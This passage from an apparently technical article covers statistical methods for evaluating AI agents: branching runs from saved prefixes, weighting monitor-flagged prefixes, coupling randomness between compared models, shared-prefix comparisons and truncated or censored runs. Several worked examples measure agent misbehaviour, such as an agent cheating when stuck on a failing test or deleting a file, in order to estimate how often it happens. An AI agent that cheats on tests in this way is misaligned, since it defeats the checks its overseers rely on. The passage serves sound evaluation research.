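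*Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) proves a related result for training methods that sample from a fixed prefix until they find a correct solution. As the number of attempts grows, the distribution of the solutions found converges to a limit. This limit matches the distribution of correct solutions sampled without a fixed prefix only if every correct solution the model could produce begins with the chosen prefix.

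One prefix is enough when the question is about that prefix, such as how likely an agent was to delete a file at a particular moment in a recorded run. The advice on K and m then reverses. Wang and colleagues study how much better one line of reasoning is than the alternatives, and show that adding more lines leaves an error that only more continuations per line can remove. For the overall success rate, adding continuations leaves an error that only more prefixes can remove. Researchers therefore have to choose their target quantity before dividing the sampling budget between prefixes and continuations.

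### Prefixes chosen because they look interesting

Researchers who study misbehaviour will want to branch from suspicious moments, because most prefixes don't lead to misbehaviour. Suppose they have 1,000 saved prefixes from independent runs, and an automated monitor flags 100 of them. The agent goes on to misbehave in 40% of continuations from flagged prefixes and 2% of continuations from the rest, so the overall rate is 5.8%. Sampling continuations only from flagged prefixes would give an estimate of 40%. Sampling them from 50 flagged and 50 unflagged prefixes, and averaging without weights, would give 21%.

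Weighting each prefix by the inverse of its known selection probability solves the problem. If the researchers draw 50 prefixes at random from each group, a flagged prefix has a 1 in 2 chance of selection and gets a weight of 2, while an unflagged one has a 1 in 18 chance and gets a weight of 18. The weighted average is again 5.8%. The method still works if the monitor is inaccurate, but the estimate is less precise. Every prefix must have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for a kind of prefix that the researchers never sample.

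Unequal weights can raise or lower the variance. A common approximation in Kalton and colleagues' chapter gives a design effect of 1.64 for these weights, but it relies on flagged and unflagged prefixes having the same average and variance. Here they do not, and the extra sampling goes to the group whose outcomes are less certain. With one continuation per prefix, the variance is about 30% lower than for 100 prefixes drawn with equal chances. When a researcher picks striking moments from transcripts by hand, the selection probabilities are unknown, so the results describe only the chosen prefixes.

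The choice of branch point within a run can cause the same bias. A rule such as "branch when the agent first edits a test file" avoids it if the rule uses only what has happened so far, and if runs that never meet the condition stay in the average with their own outcomes. "Branch just before the agent's fatal mistake" uses the run's ending to pick the prefix, so the chosen prefixes are not a fair sample of the agent's prefixes. Fresh continuations from such a prefix still give an unbiased estimate of that prefix's own value. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves this for branch points fixed before the new sampling begins.

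The original ending of such a run is a biased sample even of what follows its own prefix. Fu and colleagues measured this bias with a baseline training method that found text the model had been unlikely to write, went back to the point just before it, and sampled a fresh continuation. Over 1,536 pairs, the original branches had an average reward 7.8 percentage points lower than the fresh ones, although both started from the same prefix. In a related comparison, on the scale that their method uses for training, original and fresh branches differed by 0.076, while two fresh branches differed by only 0.001. So when something in the original ending led to the choice of prefix, the analysis should leave that ending out.

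Filtering prefixes after their continuations have finished also causes bias. *BranPO* (2026), another training method, keeps only prefixes that produced both successes and failures, because those carry the clearest training signal. The average outcome over m continuations is an unbiased estimate of the prefix value without this filter, but with it the average always lies between 1/m and 1 − 1/m. If every prefix had four continuations, each with a 10% chance of misbehaviour, the filtered estimate would average about 29%.

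### Estimates and intervals from branched runs

The correct analysis is to average the outcomes within each prefix, then average those results across prefixes, weighting the prefixes if they had different chances of being selected. This equals the plain average of all outcomes when every prefix has the same number of continuations and the same weight. Otherwise the two can differ. For instance, if the researchers gave extra continuations to prefixes that had already shown misbehaviour, the plain average would count those prefixes too heavily.

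With equal weights, the standard error is the standard deviation of the K prefix averages divided by √K. Calculating it doesn't require a separate estimate of r, because the spread of the averages already includes both B and W/m. Suppose ten prefixes with four continuations each produce 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 successes. The estimated success rate is 50%. The prefix averages have a variance of 0.139, so the standard error is √(0.139/10), or 11.8 percentage points. With only ten prefixes, a 95% interval should use the t distribution, which gives 23% to 77%. Treating the 40 outcomes as independent would have given 35% to 65%.

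The same data serve as a pilot for a larger study. For each prefix, the variance estimate is the share of successes times the share of failures, multiplied by m/(m − 1) to correct for the small number of continuations. The average over the ten prefixes is W = 0.167. Subtracting W/m from the variance of the prefix averages gives B = 0.097. At $8 per prefix and $2 per continuation, m* is 2.6, so the larger study should use two or three continuations. The estimate of B from ten prefixes is rough and can even be negative, but this matters less because the optimum is flat.

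For more complicated estimates, a bootstrap is often easier than a formula. It draws K prefixes at random with replacement from the original K, keeps all the continuations of each, and recalculates the estimate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the 95% confidence interval. Fu and colleagues resampled whole trees of branched runs 2,000 times. Resampling individual continuations instead would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. A bootstrap over very few prefixes is also unreliable, because it can only reuse the prefixes that the study sampled.

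The grouping matters because of how the researchers sampled the runs, not merely because some outcomes resemble each other. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about economic data. If someone takes 400 independent runs and sorts them afterwards by their first command, the outcomes within each group may well be correlated, but the ordinary standard error of the overall rate is still correct. In a branched study, each new prefix adds several outcomes to the sample at once, so the analysis has to treat them as a group.

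With several tasks, the analysis above applies within each task. For a fixed benchmark, the bootstrap resamples prefixes separately within each task, but for a claim about a wider population of tasks, it resamples whole tasks, each with all its prefixes and continuations. In the second case, branching reduces only the within-task variance, which was about a third of the total in the 128-task coding experiment described earlier.

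## Shared randomness between compared conditions: theory and tests

Branching reduces the cost of estimating a rate under one condition. When a study compares two conditions, it can also cancel some of the noise. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the outcomes of one run under each condition. The variance of their difference is

Var(Y₁ − Y₂) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₂) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₂)

The covariance is zero for independent runs. If the two outcomes tend to rise and fall together, the covariance is positive, and the variance of the difference is lower than for independent runs by twice the covariance.

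Suppose conditions 1 and 2 have true success rates of 0.5 and 0.6. With independent runs, the variance of the difference in outcomes is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49. The best possible coupling uses one uniform random number u between 0 and 1 for both outcomes, so that condition 1 succeeds when u is below 0.5 and condition 2 succeeds when u is below 0.6. The outcomes then differ only when u falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens in 10% of pairs, and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

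| Correlation between paired outcomes | Variance of the difference | Runs per condition for a standard error of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent runs) | 0.49 | 544 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 490 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 327 |
| 0.75 | 0.12 | 136 |
| 0.82 (the maximum for these rates) | 0.09 | 100 |

Coupling changes only which runs are paired across conditions. Each condition's runs keep their usual distribution, so coupling adds no bias to the estimated difference in rates relative to full independent runs. But a negative correlation would increase the variance, which could reach 0.89 in this example.

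### Sharing tasks, random draws or a prefix

Two conditions can most easily share a set of tasks. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing differences question by question, and the earlier formula for two agents on the same tasks already includes the resulting reduction in variance. Most of the remaining variance is run-to-run noise.

Sharing random draws (common random numbers) can reduce that noise. If C is the covariance between two paired outcomes on the same task, the run-to-run term in the earlier formula becomes

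(E[p₁(1 − p₁)] + E[p₂(1 − p₂)] − 2E[C]) / (MN)

Most of the error in Wang's comparison of two similar models on SWE-bench Verified came from run-to-run noise, so a large C would save a lot of money there.

Two conditions can also share a prefix if the researcher restores one saved state and continues the run from it under each condition. This removes variation that arose before the branch point from the comparison, but it also changes the quantity being estimated, because the conditions cannot affect the early part of the run.

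### Giving two models the same noise

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, share random draws between language models with the Gumbel-max method. It works as follows at each position in the text:

1. The first model assigns a probability p<sub>t</sub> to every token t in the vocabulary.
2. The sampler draws a random number u<sub>t</sub> between 0 and 1 for every token and converts it into noise, g<sub>t</sub> = −log(−log u<sub>t</sub>). This noise follows the Gumbel distribution.
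3. The sampler picks the token with the highest value of log p<sub>t</sub> + g<sub>t</sub>. Token t wins with probability exactly p<sub>t</sub>, so the model's output has the same distribution as in ordinary sampling.
4. For the second model, the sampler adds the same g<sub>t</sub> to that model's own log-probabilities and again picks the highest.

With a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, the first model might give A a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.7. The first picks A when g<sub>A</sub> − g<sub>B</sub> is above −0.41, and the second when it is above −0.85. So whenever the first model picks A, the second does too. They disagree in 10% of draws, compared with 46% if each had its own noise.

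### Why the same seed is not enough

A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, but not which decision each number goes to. Corvelo Benz and colleagues could use equal seeds because their sampler draws one noise value for every vocabulary token at every position, and because they made the vocabularies match. One of their Qwen models had four more tokens in its vocabulary than the others. Without a correction, its noise would have been misaligned with the other models' noise from the second position onwards. They avoided this by sampling every Qwen model from the larger vocabulary and giving the missing tokens a probability of zero.

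Inverse-transform sampling lays the token probabilities end to end, draws a single number and picks the token whose interval contains it. If one model moves a little probability from an early token to a late one, all the boundaries between them shift, and the same number can select a different token. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, measured this effect on pairs of synthetic distributions with a total variation distance of 0.18, meaning that 18% of the probability would have to move to turn one into the other. The best possible coupling agrees on 82% of draws at that distance. Inverse-transform sampling with a shared number agreed on between 0.4% and 63%, with the lowest figures for large vocabularies. Reaching 82% requires both models' probabilities at every draw, whereas Gumbel-max needs only the shared noise.

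An extra draw anywhere in the program also breaks the match. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain this with a disease model. In their example, a simulated vaccine has no effect, but the program still draws a number for each recipient to check whether it worked. Every later event, such as the next contact or recovery, then receives a different random number than in the scenario without the vaccine, so the outcomes diverge even though the vaccine did nothing. One additional tool call can have the same effect in an agent's environment.

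Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, measured a related failure in a tool-use benchmark with random tool errors. They restored saved states and continued from them using a fixed script instead of a model. The restored and original runs had the same seed but diverged in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. They diverged because the original run had already used part of the random sequence, while the restored run started again from the beginning. Saving the position in the sequence removed every divergence. Only a comparison with the original run could reveal the error, because five restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states. The final grades matched in every case because the script retried failed calls. The experiment does not measure how a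 model would have reacted.

### Tests on short answers

Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that coupling reduces the variance of the difference between two models' scores in two cases. In the first, both models always answer with one of the same two tokens, such as "true" or "false". In the second, the answer can be any single token, exactly one token is correct, the sampler uses Gumbel-max, and the two models' probabilities are sufficiently close. Coupling is least necessary in the two-token case, because a researcher with access to the token probabilities could calculate the success rate without sampling.

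Their general formula for the saving is twice the covariance between the two scores, taken over prompts and draws together. This overstates what coupling adds, because both designs already use the same prompts. The correct saving is twice the average covariance within a prompt. It is positive in both proven cases, and the experiments measure it for each question.

The main experiment compared six Llama models, three of them compressed versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model, on multiple-choice questions with ten samples per question. On college computer science questions, coupling the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models required 40% fewer samples than independent generation to reach an error of 3.4 percentage points. For more similar pairs, the saving went up to 75%.

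Pairing did not help when the models were very different, because their scores were essentially uncorrelated. Among pairs of Qwen models, coupling cut the number of samples needed by at least 10% for about 40% of pairs on the computer science questions, 61% on school maths problems and 32% on short programming problems. The maths prompt asked for a single number, so only the programming problems had long answers. They also had the smallest share of pairs that benefited, but one benchmark of each type is not enough to show that answer length was the cause.

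These results suit comparisons between a model and a slightly changed version of it, such as a compressed or further trained one. They might also suit comparisons between two prompts for the same model, if the prompts lead to similar token probabilities.

### Win rates change under coupling

Coupling changes the win rate but not the average difference in scores. In a pairwise evaluation, a judge sees one answer from each model and picks the better one or declares a tie. Suppose each answer is either good or bad, and the two models give good answers 50% and 60% of the time. The second model leads by 10 percentage points with or without coupling. With independent draws, it wins 30% of comparisons and loses 20%. With perfect coupling, it wins 10% and loses none, because the other comparisons are ties.

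With three or more models, the ranking by average win rate can change as well. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct an example with two prompts and three models, whose chances of a good answer are:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Second prompt | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Average win rate, independent | 0.155 | 0.157 | 0.162 |
| Average win rate, coupled | 0.053 | 0.023 | 0.030 |

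In this example, Model 1 ranks last with independent draws and first with coupled ones. The coupled ranking matches the ranking by average chance of a good answer.

They also saw a change in practice, when GPT-4o judged answers to 500 user questions. With independent draws, the 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit version tied for first place, with average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With coupled draws, they averaged 36.7% and 35.6%, and the full model ranked first alone. Anyone reporting win rates therefore has to state which design they used, and should not put win rates from coupled runs in the same table as published rates from independent ones. For a yes-or-no outcome, reporting the difference in success rates avoids the problem.

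### Paired seeds in an economic simulation

Much larger gains are possible when the seed determines something that lasts for the whole run. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, used a simulated economy in which 100 households and a government learn by trial and error. Sharma trained the government with and without the option of paying a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The measures of output and wealth inequality had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 across the two conditions.

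Sharma then analysed the same 44 runs twice, once as pairs and once as if they were independent. When the government aimed at both growth and equality, the paired 95% interval for output per person was a tenth as wide as the independent one. The estimated change in wealth inequality was −0.039, with a paired interval of −0.052 to −0.027 and an independent interval of −0.097 to 0.018. The independent interval includes zero, so only the paired analysis could establish that inequality fell. Across all reported outcomes and aims, pairing narrowed the intervals by 40% to 90%.

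According to the variance formula, pairing does not reduce variance when the correlation is zero and increases it when the correlation is negative, but no correlation reported for this simulation was close to zero. Sharma suggests that each seed leads learning towards one of a few tax regimes, and that adding the payment only adjusts the policy within that regime. If so, the shared randomness would still have an effect at the end of training. The random draws used to sample an agent's tokens may not have such a lasting effect.

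### What happens to the correlation in a long agent run

Coupled token noise is matched by position, so it no longer lines up once the two texts differ. If one run has an extra word at token 500, the noise for token 501 applies to different parts of the text in the two runs. A noise value that favours the word "delete" may then affect a command in one run and a comment in the other.

The texts are also unlikely to stay identical for long. No coupling can make two models agree on a token with probability above 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between their predictions. If d is 0.001 at every token, the chance that the texts still match is at most 37% after 1,000 tokens and 0.005% after 10,000. The 200-step run in the earlier cost example contained about 100,000 tokens of model output. Even at temperature 0, one model's repeated runs typically diverged by token 56.

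The mathematics of branching gives a rough estimate of how much coupling could still reduce variance. Two coupled runs share a prefix until their texts differ. If the later draws have unrelated effects, the runs then behave like separate continuations of that prefix. For two similar conditions, the correlation between outcomes is therefore about r, the share of the variance that is settled at the point of divergence. If the runs diverge in the first 1% and r is 5% there, coupling the tokens reduces the variance of the difference by about 5%, so the 75% saving on multiple-choice questions would not carry over.

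This is still only an argument, because Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested single answers and Mahale tested synthetic distributions without a language model. Anyone who controls the sampler can easily measure the correlation by running 50 coupled pairs on a few tasks and computing the covariance within each task. Researchers who use a hosted model usually cannot set its token noise, so they would need the provider's cooperation.

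### Partial remedies

Randomness in the environment is easier to share because it doesn't have to depend on the agent's wording. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) simulates a back office in which an agent handles customers' orders while tools fail at random. A "schedule" assigns a random draw to each event, identified by the tool, the record it acts on and how many times the agent has made that request. Two runs that make the same request for the same customer meet the same fault, even if the wording or the step differs.

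To measure how much the faults contributed to variation in the agent's results, Sakib ran it eight times under each of eight fault schedules on 16 tasks. The schedule explained 33% to 38% of the variance in reward before training and 44% to 53% afterwards. If two conditions reacted to faults in the same way, sharing schedules between them would reduce the variance of their difference by the same percentages. But Sakib shared schedules between runs of one agent for training, so the gain for a comparison of two conditions is an extrapolation. The fault rate was also high, at 25% of eligible tool calls, and reliable tools would leave much less noise to cancel.

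*Belief-State Engine (2026)*, a study of language models that plan with incomplete information, shares even more randomness between the methods it compares. Each seed fixes the hidden starting state, the observation noise and any other chance events in the environment. The protocol also fixes the model's sampling seed.

Simulated users, which many customer-service benchmarks rely on, combine environmental randomness with token noise. Researchers can give both conditions a user with the same goal, hidden facts and level of patience. If a language model plays the user, its replies will still diverge once the agent's messages do. Sakib's figures cover only tool faults, so researchers can't use them to predict the saving from a shared user.

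Keying can also apply to tokens. The sampler computes each noise value from the run's seed, the step number, the position within the step and the token, instead of taking the next number in a sequence. An extra word in step 3 then doesn't change the noise in step 4. Mahale derives the requirement that draws depend only on such a key, but the method is untested on agents. It also can't match steps that no longer correspond, since step 12 may be a search in one run and an edit in the other. Buffalo and colleagues make the same point about disease models, where an event that happens in only one scenario has no counterpart in the other.

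In agent-based simulations, each random draw can be assigned to a particular simulated person. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports larger gains for smaller populations, with some benefit remaining at 10,000 people. An AI agent run has fewer events that can be matched between conditions when the agent changes its plan.

A placebo comparison, in which both conditions are identical, can check any of these set-ups. Every coupled pair should produce two identical runs. Where server batching makes that impossible, the rate of disagreement within pairs shows how much noise the coupling fails to control.

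### Comparisons from a shared prefix

Restoring the same state for both conditions removes the problem of early divergence. If K prefixes each have m continuations per condition, the variance of the estimated difference is

Var(V₁ − V₂)/K + (W₁ + W₂)/(Km)

where V₁ and V₂ are the values of the same prefix under the two conditions, and W₁ and W₂ are the average variances among continuations. Good and bad luck before the branch point cancels as far as it affects both conditions equally. For the earlier agent whose runs were nearly decided by the branch point, W was 0.05. If a condition had no effect, one pair of continuations would give a variance of 0.10, compared with 0.50 for two independent runs. The pair would also cost $12 instead of $20, since it needs only one $8 prefix.

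What this design measures is the effect from the branch point on. Let x be a prefix. The full difference between the conditions has two parts:

full difference = E<sub>x from 1</sub>[V₂(x) − V₁(x)] + ( E<sub>x from 2</sub>[V₂(x)] − E<sub>x from 1</sub>[V₂(x)] )

Continuations from condition 1's prefixes estimate the first part. The design does not estimate the remaining part, which is the effect of reaching different prefixes.

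Suppose a researcher tests whether a warning in the prompt reduces cheating. Without the warning, 40% of runs get stuck on a failing test, and the agent cheats in 25% of those. With the warning, the agent plans more carefully, so only 20% of runs get stuck, and it cheats in 20% of those. In full runs, cheating falls from 10% to 4%. If the researcher instead takes prefixes from runs without the warning and adds the warning just after the agent gets stuck, cheating falls only from 10% to 8%. The shared-prefix design misses two thirds of the effect, however many continuations the researcher samples.

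Pakhomov and Nijkamp make the same distinction for experiments that edit an agent's history. If the environment stays as it was, the experiment measures only the direct effect of what the agent reads. They also warn that deleting an error from the transcript while leaving the damaged files in place puts the agent in a situation that a real run would not produce. Measuring the total effect requires branching the run before the error.

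The design fits best when the condition cannot affect the run before the branch point, as with context compression, which replaces the agent's growing history with a summary. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 197 compressions in an environment of simulated apps. At each one, they restored the environment and ran nine continuations with the full history and nine with the summary. The summary made the rest of the run longer at 151 of the 197 compressions, usually by five steps or fewer, and lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points at 11.

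Nine continuations per condition is a small sample for judging a single point. Even if every continuation were a coin flip under both conditions, about three of the 197 points would show a drop that large by chance. So the 11 large drops are probably not all noise, but many of the smaller drops could be.

An earlier study, *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covered more compression points by stopping each continuation after at most five actions. It used 590 compressions and 4,640 continuations. The summary caused 0.108 more blocked or failed actions at the first step. Five actions are enough to detect such immediate mistakes, but not to show whether the agent would have recovered and completed the task.

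Local effects can add up to the total effect under certain conditions. In their later paper, Min and colleagues prove that the overall loss from compression equals the sum of the losses at each compression in a run, averaged over runs made with compression. This requires measuring each loss by comparing continuations that have no further compression. The result holds because the agent behaves identically between compressions, so the value just after one compression equals, on average, the value just before the next. A changed system prompt can affect the agent's behavior at every step, so the same calculation would need a branch point at every step. Min and colleagues still test each revised summary prompt in complete runs, since a new prompt changes which states the agent reaches.

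### Keeping the pairs and changing the seeds

The saving from shared randomness exists only if the analysis keeps track of which outcomes belong together. Suppose 100 coupled pairs have these results:

| | Condition 2 succeeds | Condition 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 succeeds | 49 | 1 |
| Condition 1 fails | 11 | 39 |

The success rates are 50% and 60%. From these two rates alone, the standard error of the difference is 7.0 points, and the 95% interval is −4 to 24 points. The paired analysis computes a difference for each pair (1, 0 or −1) and divides the standard deviation of those differences by √100, which gives a standard error of 3.3 points and a 95% interval of 3 to 17 points.

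The records therefore need to include the task, the seed or schedule, any prefix, and both outcomes. Analysts should decide in advance how to handle pairs in which one run crashed. Dropping these pairs biases the difference if one condition causes more crashes. When several pairs share a task or a prefix, the analysis should first average their differences and then calculate the standard error from those averages, as with branched runs.

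Estimating the effect of a condition requires averaging over many pairs, because a single pair is weak evidence about cause even with perfect coupling. Mahale simulated a four-step chain, changed its decisive step and kept the later random draws fixed. In about 10% of runs, the outcome stayed the same because the step's direct effect and its effect through a later step cancelled out.

Two conditions can share a schedule, but each new pair of runs should normally get a new one, because reusing a schedule within a condition makes its runs less informative. If a researcher runs one agent eight times on a single schedule that explains 35% of the variance, the design effect is 3.45, so the eight runs provide only as much information as 2.3 independent runs.

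Over the life of a project, a team that tests every prompt on the same 20 seeds will tend to select prompts that suit those seeds. Suppose it tries 20 equally good prompts, and the seeds shift each prompt's score by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best-scoring prompt will on average appear 5.6 points better than it is. Repeating the test on the same seeds would reproduce much of that advantage and so appear to confirm it. Teams can keep one set of seeds for development, but the final comparison needs seeds that nobody has used to choose between the conditions.

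## Shortened runs: what stopping early saves and what it misses

Truncation (stopping runs early) usually biases an estimate, because the estimate misses whatever would have happened after the stop. Branching and shared randomness leave an estimate unbiased when the researcher sets them up correctly.

### When the bias outweighs the saving

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of full runs, but only 2% of runs contain misbehaviour in the first half. If half a run costs half as much, a researcher can afford either 100 full runs or 200 half runs. The standard error is 3.0 percentage points for the full runs and √(0.02 × 0.98 / 200), or 1.0 point, for the half runs, but the half runs' estimates average 2% instead of 10%. Their root mean squared error is therefore √(8² + 1²), or 8.1 points, nearly all of it bias. Since late steps cost more than early ones, half a run may cost only a quarter as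 much as a full one, but even 400 half runs would have a root mean squared error of 8.0 points.

The usual confidence interval doesn't account for cases missed by stopping early. Four cases in 200 runs stopped halfway give a 95% interval of about 1% to 5%, which excludes the true rate.

Half runs would be the better choice if they missed less of the 10 points. On a budget of 100 full runs, they have the smaller error if they miss less than about 2.3 points. On a budget of 400, they must miss less than 1.1.

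Truncating runs can lower but not raise the measured share of runs in which the agent ever misbehaves. It can raise a measured success rate, however, because an agent may break a working solution later in the run. Stopping a run as soon as the agent misbehaves does not bias the misbehaviour rate, because further steps cannot change whether it misbehaved. This shortens few runs when misbehaviour is rare.

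### How much a cap changes measured success

The largest study of token caps is AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026). It ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks, with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in only five of those runs was it told whether each answer it submitted was correct. The program compressed the agent's history when it grew too long.

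The researchers used one set of runs to estimate results at every lower token cap. They recorded the token count at which each run first reached its best score, then calculated the share of runs that had reached their best score by each cap. Because every cap uses the same runs, luck in sampling cannot make a higher cap look worse. The method assumes that the agent would have acted the same way under a lower cap, which may be false if the agent knows its budget.

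| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 maths problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

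A low cap is not safe on the two coding benchmarks, despite their small gains, because their usual budgets are already large. According to AISI's summary, raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. The scoring also favours long runs because it counts a run as solved if any submission was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models found good answers and then moved away from them.

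Other work has found that larger budgets eventually stop helping. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports a plateau across ten models, although it left out methods that compress the agent's history, which the AISI study relied on. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applied lower budgets retrospectively to completed runs on two security benchmarks. Success on the hacking tasks rose with the budget, but larger budgets brought no meaningful improvement on the defensive tasks. A researcher therefore can't take a safe cap from one benchmark and use it on another.

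A cap can also distort comparisons between models. AISI measures a model's "time horizon" on hacking tasks, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The higher cap also made the trend over the past year's models about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. The tokens needed for a task grow roughly in proportion to the time a person needs, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first.

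In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) compared two models on the same seven coding tasks, giving each model five runs per task and up to 30 model calls per run. After every action, they ran hidden tests on a copy of the agent's work to find when each run first reached a correct solution. With all 30 calls, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 29 of 35 runs and DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 24, a gap of 14 points. Luna had solved all 29 by call 16, when 27 of DeepSeek's runs were still going. Capping runs at 16 calls would have widened the gap to at least 60 points.

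Longer runs do not always add successes. Jain and Vedam gave Luna 20 new runs of up to 60 calls on four tasks it had failed in all five earlier attempts. One run succeeded, at call 17, so allowing more than 30 calls added no successes.

### Truncated trajectories in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a theory of when shortened runs are worthwhile. There the agent collects a numerical reward at each step, and the target quantity is the average total reward, usually with a reward at step t multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup> for some γ below 1. Early rewards then count for more, so it can pay to sample the early steps more often. Poiani, Metelli and Restelli (2023), in *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning*, mix runs of different lengths and estimate the total as

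Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> × (sum of the rewards observed at step t) / n<sub>t</sub>

where n<sub>t</sub> is the number of runs that reached step t. Dividing by n<sub>t</sub> stops the early steps from counting too much merely because more runs include them. The estimate is unbiased if the researcher fixes the lengths in advance and at least one run has full length. For a given guaranteed precision, this design improves on full runs when they are much longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps. At γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, it needs roughly a tenth as many steps in total, ignoring constant factors.

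In a later paper, Poiani, Metelli and colleagues (2024), in *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation*, derive the exact variance for lengths fixed in advance:

variance = Σ<sub>t</sub> f<sub>t</sub> / n<sub>t</sub>

Here f<sub>t</sub> is the variance of the discounted reward at step t plus twice its covariance with the sum of all later discounted rewards. If the only reward comes at the last step, as in a coding task graded once at the end, every f<sub>t</sub> except the last is zero. The variance of the estimate then depends only on the number of full runs, so money spent on shorter runs is wasted.

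Misbehaviour that a monitor can detect as it happens is different, because the first instance can count as a reward of 1 at that step, with no discounting. Under the formula, full runs are still best in the opening example, where most misbehaviour comes late. If the shares were reversed, with 8% of runs first misbehaving in the first half and 2% in the second, the best plan would be to start 131 runs and finish 69 of them, which would give a standard error of 2.9 points instead of 3.0 for the same money. If the second half also cost three times as much as the first, the best plan would have 28% lower variance than full runs on the same budget.

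Nobody knows f<sub>t</sub> in advance, so the 2024 paper also tests an adaptive method that uses each batch of runs to set the length of the next ones. This biases the estimate because the lengths depend on rewards already observed, although the error shrinks to zero as the budget grows. In a navigation task with rewards near the end, the adaptive method shifted to long runs and did as well as full runs, while the 2023 schedule stopped too many runs before the reward.

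### Treating stopped runs as censored

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends before some patients have relapsed. They call these patients censored, because they know only that no relapse had happened by the time they stopped watching. Survival analysis estimates the risk of relapse in each period from the patients still under observation, then multiplies together the chances of getting through each period.

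In the opening example, suppose a researcher starts 100 runs and picks half of them at random to stop at the midpoint. Two of the 100 misbehave in the first half, one from each group. Of the 49 that continue, four misbehave in the second half. The estimated rate is

1 − (98/100) × (45/49) = 10%

Some runs have to go to the end, because if every run stops at the midpoint, survival analysis can estimate the rate only up to that point.

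The method is valid only if stopping is unrelated to a run's chance of success. A spending cap can easily violate this condition, because failing runs tend to be more expensive. If the analysis measures time in steps, the cap removes likely failures early, and the remaining runs overstate the success rate. Khanal and colleagues had a related problem in a pilot study, when three models on free accounts used up their daily quotas after the short tasks and before the long ones. This inflated the apparent success rate by up to 15%.

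Runs that end on their own are not censored. In Jain and Vedam's 60-call experiment, 17 of the 20 runs ended because the agent gave three invalid responses in a row. Those runs would never have succeeded, so they count as failures. Suppose 40 of 100 runs fail this way at the midpoint and 30 of the other 60 later succeed. The success rate is 30%, but treating the 40 as censored would give 50%.

### Continuing a random fraction of runs

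Another way to remove the bias is to take every run to the midpoint, then continue each one with a known probability q. A run that misbehaves in the first half counts once, and a run that first misbehaves in the second half counts 1/q times. With q = 0.25, each late case counts four times because, on average, three others are missed for each one observed. The estimate is unbiased for any q above zero, but its variance grows as q shrinks because it depends on a few heavily weighted runs.

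The table shows the root mean squared error, in percentage points, for a budget of 100 full runs when both halves cost the same.

| Fraction continued (q) | 2% early, 8% late | 8% early, 2% late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full runs) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| 0 (half runs, biased) | 8.1 | 2.8 |

In the last column, the biased half runs do slightly better than any unbiased choice at this budget, but their error can never fall below 2 points. The best fraction is

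q* = √( p<sub>late</sub> / (p<sub>early</sub> − p²) × c<sub>early</sub> / c<sub>late</sub> )

where p<sub>early</sub> and p<sub>late</sub> are the shares of runs that first misbehave in each half, p is their sum, and the c terms are the costs of the halves. The formula gives 0.53 for the last column. For the other column it gives more than 1, which means that every run should continue. The same is true of any outcome that the grader can score only at the end, since the first half then adds nothing to the estimate.

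As with the weighted prefixes in branching, the fraction of runs continued can differ between groups of runs, as long as the researcher knows each fraction and none is zero. For example, a researcher could continue every suspicious run and one in five of the others.

### Predicting the outcome and correcting the prediction

For outcomes scored only at the end, the first half becomes useful if it helps to predict the result. Suppose a researcher stops most of N runs early, predicts the outcome of all N from their early steps, and completes a random n of them. The corrected estimate is

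average prediction over all N runs + average of (outcome − prediction) over the n complete runs

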